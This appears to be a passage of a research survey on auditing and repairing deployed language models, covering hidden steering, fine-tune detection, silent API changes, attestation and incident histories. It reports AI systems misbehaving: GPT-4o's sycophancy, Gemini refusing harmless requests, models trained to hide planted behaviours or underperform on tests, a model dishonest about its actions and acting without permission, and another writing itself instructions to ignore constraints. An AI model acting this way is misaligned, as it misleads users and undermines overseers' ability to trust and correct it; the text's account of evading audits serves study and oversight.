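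As with language models, run-time safeguards such as negative prompts work on an image generator only while its developer controls the hosting. Anyone who downloads a model with a concept erased can try all the recovery methods above or simply fine-tune the concept back in.

Developers also have to decide what to erase. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose the related style of Edvard Munch. A method that removes the underlying pictures is more likely to affect both, and current methods don't let developers control precisely where the erasure stops.

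## Can an outsider find out which layer causes a behaviour?

Suppose the coffee company's assistant starts recommending a rival's grinder. The company hasn't changed its system prompt, but it rents the model and can't see what the host has done. The host may have changed the weights, a steering vector, a logit rule or its own standing instructions. The company wants to know what changed, whether the change is still in force, how it affects the replies and who is responsible.

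Test conversations can show an outsider what the assistant does today, but not why. A dated version history can help by showing what someone changed and whether they have undone it, but neither source is enough alone, because the history doesn't show how the change affects customers. Knowing which layer caused a behaviour also doesn't settle who is responsible. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recall three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok answered users on X under a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

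### Two systems with the same replies

Camargo calls the difficulty of tracing a behaviour to its layer the *Inference Attribution Problem* and proves that replies alone can't solve it. Take one fixed context. Let P(w) be the probability that the base model gives to the next token w, and Q(w) the probability with which users actually receive it. The only assumption is that Q gives no weight to tokens that P rules out. The host can then add the following score to each logit:

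s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

The softmax makes probabilities proportional to exp(z), so adding s(w) to z(w) multiplies P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which gives Q(w). Q already sums to 1, so it needs no rescaling. A second host could produce the same Q without adding s(w), by running a different model whose next-token probabilities are already Q.

For example, the base model might name the rival's brand with a probability of 0.8 and the company's own with 0.2, while the system customers use names them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A logit rule that adds log 0.5 (−0.69) to the rival's token and log 3 (1.10) to the company's would produce these probabilities, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A model fine-tuned to give 0.4 and 0.6 directly would produce them too. An outsider who ran a million test conversations could estimate the 0.4 more precisely but still couldn't tell which system was in use.

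The proof covers one token, but the scores may depend on everything generated so far, so the host can do the same at every step and match whole replies. Camargo extends the point informally to hidden prompts, retrieved documents and activation steering. The extension is certain for a constant steering vector, because adding one is exactly equivalent to changing a bias.

In practice, the two layers are often easier to tell apart. To compute s(w) in every context, the host needs Q for each one, which generally means running a second model. A fixed table of token scores takes much less computation, but it shifts the odds between two brands by the same factor everywhere. If an auditor finds this pattern, a table is a more likely explanation than retraining. This is only a judgement about plausibility, and a host that wanted to hide the rule could vary the factor.

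Someone with access to the inside of the system can tell which layer causes the behaviour. In the example, the logits before any rule is applied correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one system and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Running the host's actual weights without the rest of its software gives the same information. A public copy of the weights helps less. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2, the host must have changed something, but it may have fine-tuned its own copy instead of adding a rule. Token probabilities from the host don't identify the layer if they describe the served distribution, because they only measure Q more exactly. Developers have the necessary access to their own systems, as OpenAI did when it investigated a verbal habit of ChatGPT.

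Camargo is mainly concerned with hidden advertising and suggests testing for it by asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and checking whether it favours the same brand each time. This could reveal a preference but not its source. The argument is conceptual, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its assistant this way.

### What each kind of change leaves behind

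A system prompt is the easiest layer to inspect if you can get a copy. Anyone can read it, and a program can quickly compare two versions. If the coffee company added "unless the customer asks about filters" to its rule, a reviewer would see the exact words. But a prompt can change minutes after the review, and its text doesn't show what the model will do. The models that Geng and colleagues tested often ignored the system prompt when a user contradicted it.

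Users can sometimes extract a hidden prompt. *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek news report from in.gr, describes a hobbyist from Iceland who got the most popular chatbots to output their prompts, which ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words. An extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a published one because the model may leave out or make up parts of it. Getting the same text in several separate conversations makes it more credible.

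Activation and logit rules leave no text in the context for a user to extract. The host's engineers can look them up, but only some are readable. A table that lowers the score of a rival's name is easy to understand, but a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers.

Weights allow a more exact check than any of these. A program can reduce a file of any size to a short string called a *hash*, which changes if even one weight changes. An auditor who recorded the hash last year can use it to check whether the file has changed, but not how large the change was or what effect it had. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the complete difference, but Goel, Kim and colleagues point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) that such differences are generally not interpretable. The fine-tuning data would help, but developers often don't publish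 it, or there is too much to read.

### Reading the purpose of fine-tuning

Researchers have had some success with an indirect approach, which is to run both models and compare what happens inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
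2. At each of the five positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer.
3. They translated these averages into related words with a tool called Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records the model's next-token predictions.
4. They also used the averages as steering vectors, which made the fine-tuned model write text resembling its training data.

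A model trained on false claims about baking produced words like "culinary" this way. The method even worked on a model that had learned to express a love of cats from training data containing only numbers. That model's words included "cat" and "kitty".

To test how useful this is, an agent based on GPT-5 was given the activation results and tried to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models. A similar agent without the activation results did so for only 39 per cent, although it could ask 50 questions. For details, such as the particular false claims, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent.

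These high rates depend on narrow training data. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes in every context, and this bias shows up even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents no longer identified the purpose on average. Broad fine-tuning, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The method may therefore detect a careless narrow fine-tune, but a developer who mixes the data for ordinary reasons could defeat it unintentionally.

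Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with mixed data by comparing logits instead of activations. At each position in a set of web texts, their program finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most:

Δ(w) = z_tuned(w) − z_original(w)

It then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A token's probability can rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand without the token appearing in a sampled reply, but the difference in logits reveals the rise. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every tested mixture of web text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. Minder and Dumas are also among its developers, so it still needs an independent test.

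Comparing logits helps show what changed, but Camargo's proof still applies. If an auditor takes the logits from a host that applies a scoring rule, the rule's effect will appear in Δ as if it came from training, so the auditor has to run the weights directly.

### Looking for hidden behaviour without the original model

Auditors often have no earlier version of the model to compare with. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models for this situation, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and further training taught it not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

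| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuations of many raw texts, without chat formatting | 58.0 |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2 |
| Many replies whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6 |
| Summaries of conversations with another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools in *AuditBench* need no access to activations. Each uses a second language model to write many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. This doesn't contradict the results on activation differences, because the tools in *AuditBench* examined only the altered model and couldn't subtract the original model's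 activations.

How a model learned a behaviour also strongly affects how easily an auditor can find it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of investigations of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from sample conversations were harder to audit, and the advantage of the best tools largely disappeared when training had also explicitly penalized confessions. Each of these research models had one planted behaviour, whereas an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know how many to look for. Kocher and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

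Another approach is to train a model to describe its own changes. Goel and colleagues created many small weight changes with known effects and used them to train an adapter, an add-on similar to a LoRA. When they attached the adapter to another fine-tuned version of the same model, that version described what its fine-tuning had taught it. They describe their two tests of this method as proof of concept. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that a related method was better at finding hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* than any other tool tried on it. Such descriptions still need further testing, since a model can also describe a change that never happened.

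### Detecting a silent change

Someone who can't see inside a service can still test whether it has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of replies to the same prompts, for instance one from a provider and one from the official weights. They line up two replies, count the positions at which the tokens agree, and average this count within and between the batches:

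D = (agreement within A) + (agreement within B) − 2 × (agreement between A and B)

Suppose two replies from the same batch agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different batches agree at 16. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. The program compares D with the values that arise by chance when both batches come from the same model.

In simulations with ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of the changes. These included hidden watermarks and *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test missed most slight reductions in precision. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test detected the change from replies about Wikipedia articles more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models as different from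 the weights Meta had released.

Using a batch of full replies to check a model for changes every hour is too expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between requests, so they compare averages. In tests with many small changes, the method reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

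Only 23 per cent of the accessible services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without them. The method finds inputs for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, then queries the model at the lowest temperature. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax. If one of two tied logits rises by 0.02, its token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.505 at T = 1, too small a change to notice, but to 0.88 at T = 0.01. At the lowest setting, a tiny change in the weights can therefore turn a mixture of two answers into the same answer every time. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2 a year.

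Both methods found apparent changes in real services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes in 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. When its developers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details. The method with tied tokens flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog explained one of these by showing that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different one with 14 billion. The other flagged changes have no direct confirmation.

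None of these tests identifies the layer. A new system prompt, fine-tuning and different processors can all raise an alarm. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate ordinary differences in serving from a dishonest saving, in which a provider answers some requests with a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each reply is to the advertised model:

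z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The program first chooses one temperature at which the scores average about zero, which removes the effect of changes that affect all replies alike. It then counts the replies that score above 3. If the scores were normally distributed, 200 honest replies would include about 0.3 of these on average. The alarm threshold is higher, to allow for a range of honest prompts, temperatures and other settings.

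When a tenth of 200 replies came from a substitute, the test in *API-TAIL* raised an alarm at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time for each of 26 apparently honest services. Model Equality Testing, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutions it was tried on in the preprint. The *API-TAIL* test also missed every case in one setting, where the substitute was a previous release of the advertised model. It breaks Camargo's tie by assuming that a shift across all replies is legitimate and a few odd replies are not. A host that steered every reply slightly towards a sponsor might therefore pass.

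Passing any of these tests is weak evidence of how requests outside the test are handled. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a model is being served faithfully. A provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and treat them differently.

### Proof from the provider

A provider can supply better evidence through *attestation*, a signed technical statement of what is running. It relies on a protected part of a processor that can run a program and vouch for its identity. Camargo proposes a signature over five items:

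R = Sign(H(weights), H(inference rules), H(sampler settings), H(serving code), time)

where H stands for a hash. In the two-brand example, the host with the logit rule and the host with the fine-tuned model would produce different signatures even though their replies were the same. A separate deployment record would add hashes of the system prompt, the retrieval setup and any activation rules. An auditor could then check that the prompt in use is the one they reviewed, while the public sees only the hash. This works less neatly if the prompt contains the day's stock levels, because its hash would change daily. The fixed part would need its own hash.

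Attestation addresses what is running and whether it is still in force. It can also help establish who made changes if it is combined with a signed log of them. It doesn't show what the system does to its users, and Camargo stresses that a verified rule may still be unfair or illegal. The coffee company could attest to a rule that favours its own grinders, and customers would have proof of the rule's hash without knowing that the rule exists.

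A provider can also prove mathematically that a given model produced a given reply. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster alternative exists, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

### What disclosure rules cover

in.gr reports that AI companies don't publish their system prompts. This is too sweeping. Anthropic began publishing the prompts of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI began posting Grok's in 2025. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, but readers have to trust that the published text is complete and is the one in use. Nor does it cover the prompts that other companies write when they build products on the same model, or anything stored in the weights.

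A US executive order of July 2025 on federal purchases of language models told officials to let vendors show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. It also told officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A vendor that disclosed only the system prompt could leave out a slant the model acquired in fine-tuning. Evaluations could reveal the slant if they included the right questions, but not which layer it came from. Any of these documents can also go out of date after the purchase.

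The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models focus instead on changes to the weights. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This indicative threshold is very high. All the post-training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took only about a fifth as long as the earlier stages, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, would fall far below the threshold. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how far behaviour has changed, and the threshold does not cover prompts, steering vectors or logit rules, which may need no training.

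If a grinder maker paid a host for better treatment, advertising rules would apply whichever layer the host used, from a prompt to fine-tuning. Guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship might affect how people understand a recommendation. But Camargo points out that such rules assume people can see the advertisement, and when probabilities shift only slightly, no single reply is recognizably an advertisement. An investigator would need many replies to show the preference, and then the host's records or contracts to show that somebody had paid for it.

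## How have developers repaired models already in use?

A developer investigating its own model can examine the training data, the rewards, earlier versions of the weights and the full text of its prompts. OpenAI, xAI and Google have each published accounts of faults in products already in use, including causes and repairs that outsiders could only have guessed at. But each company was explaining its own mistake, and nobody else can check most of the details.

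### ChatGPT's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The words appeared in metaphors. OpenAI noticed the increase while investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked for the word to be included. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

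The problem became much larger with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't, all written by the model during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. If the words had not affected the reward, one would expect around half.

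Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion, from a lower level. This is a mild case of the spillover that researchers have produced with narrow fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can make it worse:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a particular verbal habit.
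3. The model produces the habit more often.
4. Developers reuse the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on these examples produces the habit more readily still.

Suppose the reward doubles the share of replies with a goblin, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If the next model learns from those replies, it starts at 2 in 1,000, and the same reward takes it to 4. After five rounds the share is 32 in 1,000, although the reward never became any stronger. (These numbers are invented.)

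OpenAI removed the reward so that it would not produce more of these replies, and filtered the training data to remove the old ones. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searches identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The clearest test would have been to train a second model without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

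OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit of mentioning goblins, and mentions fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

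OpenAI published its explanation after users found the instruction in Codex and began discussing it. The explanation included a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for anyone who wants the goblins back. The command works because the instruction only suppresses a habit that is still in the weights. A lasting repair requires a model trained with the corrected rewards and data, and OpenAI gave no date for one.

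### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI had repaired a more serious fault a year earlier. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault mainly to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so a reward based on their ratings can favour flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

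The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial had a basic weakness because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

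The repair was quick:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 | Released the update to users |
| Sunday 27, late at night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Started returning to the earlier version of GPT-4o |
| About 24 hours later | Completed the return |

The system prompt may have been part of the cause too. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), compares leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the Sunday change. The earlier copy included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially blamed the system message and said that the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI's longer account doesn't mention a fault in the original prompt. The two explanations are compatible,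 since a model trained to please will probably take such an instruction further than intended. But OpenAI evidently considered the new prompt insufficient, because it replaced the model the next day.

Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o removed what the update had added, but not the tendencies the model already had. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. In May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands, and the episode lasted nearly a month. The restored model could therefore still validate a user's delusions, though a single severe case can't establish how common such conversations were.

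OpenAI also changed how it tests updates. It promised to check for sycophancy before launch and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its metrics are good.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's faults were in the text that Grok received, so the company could repair them by deleting or restoring that text. In February 2025, users on X found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a new employee and said that the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. The prompt was open to users at the time, which is how they caught it.

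The second incident, which was much more visible, began on 14 May 2025 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including a request to confirm a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours, but that xAI took more than a day to explain them. xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder (2025).

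xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to add further checks, keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It didn't name the person responsible or publish the added text.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), notes that the bot repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the cause this time was a software update, which began adding old instructions to Grok's input at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

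xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the text and checking whether the behaviour continued, and identified three lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok follow the thread it was answering, so it imitated hateful posts when the thread contained them.

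This kind of test is much easier with a prompt than with training, because a developer can delete a sentence and query the model again in seconds, but has to train again to see the effect of removing a reward.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the code and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the change itself, but the weights probably mattered too. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a small change to the prompt doesn't push other models into Nazism. The ablations suggest that the added lines were necessary for the behaviour. They don't show that a model with stronger safety training would have reacted to them in the same way.

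xAI's promise to publish its prompts didn't help outsiders find the cause. PolitiFact reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison at first thought this line was a likely cause, but the lines that xAI later blamed had never appeared in the published versions. xAI updated the public copies by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even then, outsiders would see instructions added by other code only if the system published the complete text that reaches the model.

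xAI made another repair within days. The newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler" and adopted the name. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Willison (2025) records that xAI added instructions to answer from "independent analysis" and not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Web search had brought an earlier failure back into the model's context, whereas OpenAI's goblins came back through training data. In both cases, the model learned from a record of its own odd behaviour.

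### Gemini's pictures of people

In the oldest of these cases, Google added image generation to its Gemini app in February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Some of the pictures of people were historically inaccurate or offensive, and the app refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after the launch, on 22 February according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

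Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had "tuned" Gemini's image generation to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for something general, such as football players. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended.

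Raghavan doesn't say what Google had tuned. Michigan Public (2024) calls the process fine-tuning, which would mean changed weights, but "tuned" could also cover instructions that the app adds to a user's request before passing it to Imagen 2. Google could have deleted an instruction in minutes, so its decision to switch the feature off suggests either that the fault was harder to remove or that Google wanted to test more widely before restoring it. Google began to bring the feature back for paying users in late August 2024, about six months later, with a newer image model.

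### Less flattery, more errors

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The previous version had been in use for only 22 days. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) ("Free ChatGPT gives shorter answers and flatters less") compares the two versions, using the safety report that OpenAI published with the update.

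| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. The decline of 3.05 in the mental health score is probably real. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old score was equally uncertain, the decline is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

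This looks like a side effect of a repair, but the figures don't show what caused it. Shorter answers leave out information that may earn points on a health test, although an adjustment for length should reduce that effect. The training could also have damaged something else. The benefit is harder to judge than the harm, because OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for flattery. Infobae doesn't say how OpenAI made the change either. The new version has its own safety report, which suggests that it has new weights.

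A month earlier, OpenAI had chosen not to release a faulty model. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could have added an instruction to ask first, as it had added one about goblins. An occasional mention of goblins is harmless, but an agent that ignores an instruction to ask first can do a lot of damage even if it does so only occasionally.

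### Speed, reach and recurrence

| Case | Where the fault lay | First repair | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward and reused training data | Personality retired after about four months, then an instruction in Codex | Corrected rewards and data for future models |
| GPT-4o | Rewards, perhaps also the system prompt | New system prompt about three days after the release began | Earlier model restored in about 24 hours |
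| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Replies stopped within a few hours; earlier prompt restored | New checks and published prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Bot switched off after 16 hours | Instructions deleted and code rebuilt |
| Gemini | "Tuning" of an unspecified layer | Pictures of people switched off after about three weeks | Feature restored with a newer model after about six months |

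The speed of a repair depended partly on which part of the system the developer changed and partly on how much the developer had to understand first. Switching off a feature or restoring old weights requires no diagnosis, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o's old weights while it was still working out what had gone wrong. Adding a new instruction requires only a description of the symptom. Retraining is slow even when the cause is known, and in the goblin case, finding the cause took months.

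A rollback works only if a good earlier version exists. One update introduced GPT-4o's fault, so OpenAI could return to the version before it. The goblin problem had built up over several models, and going back to a version without it would have meant giving up the newer models' other improvements.

A fault and its repair don't always affect the same products. xAI said that the July update affected only the bot on X, not other services that used its models. Mentions of goblins appeared in ChatGPT and Codex across several model generations, but the instruction that OpenAI describes applied only to Codex. If the coffee company had rented a model with that habit, its assistant might have compared a blocked grinder to a goblin, and the company would have had to write its own instruction.

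Faults recurred after both kinds of repair. The goblins returned because removing a personality left the training data unchanged. xAI twice failed to control what text reached its model. After May it promised that employees could no longer change the prompt without review, but in July a code update introduced different unwanted text. Flattery may be harder to eliminate than either fault, since users' approval is a useful signal that developers are unlikely to give up.

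### Why the cases give no failure rate

These incidents are known because many people noticed them and the companies chose to explain them. A prompt that made an assistant slightly worse at arithmetic would probably never have become news, and neither would a fault that a developer repaired before anyone complained. Counting the known incidents therefore can't show whether prompts or weight changes fail more often.

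It is also unclear how many changes went well. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o. If the sycophantic update was among them and the other four were fine, the failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. The other four may also have had faults that nobody found. xAI's public collection of prompts would probably be a better basis for counting if it had contained the instructions behind the worst incident.

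In September 2026, OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour during training and testing and announced a framework for reporting more, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints*. The company cautioned that the cases couldn't show how often such behaviour occurs because they came from different models under different conditions, as Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений* ("OpenAI's model itself added instructions to abandon restrictions") reports. The same caution applies to the repairs, which involved different companies, products and definitions of a fault.
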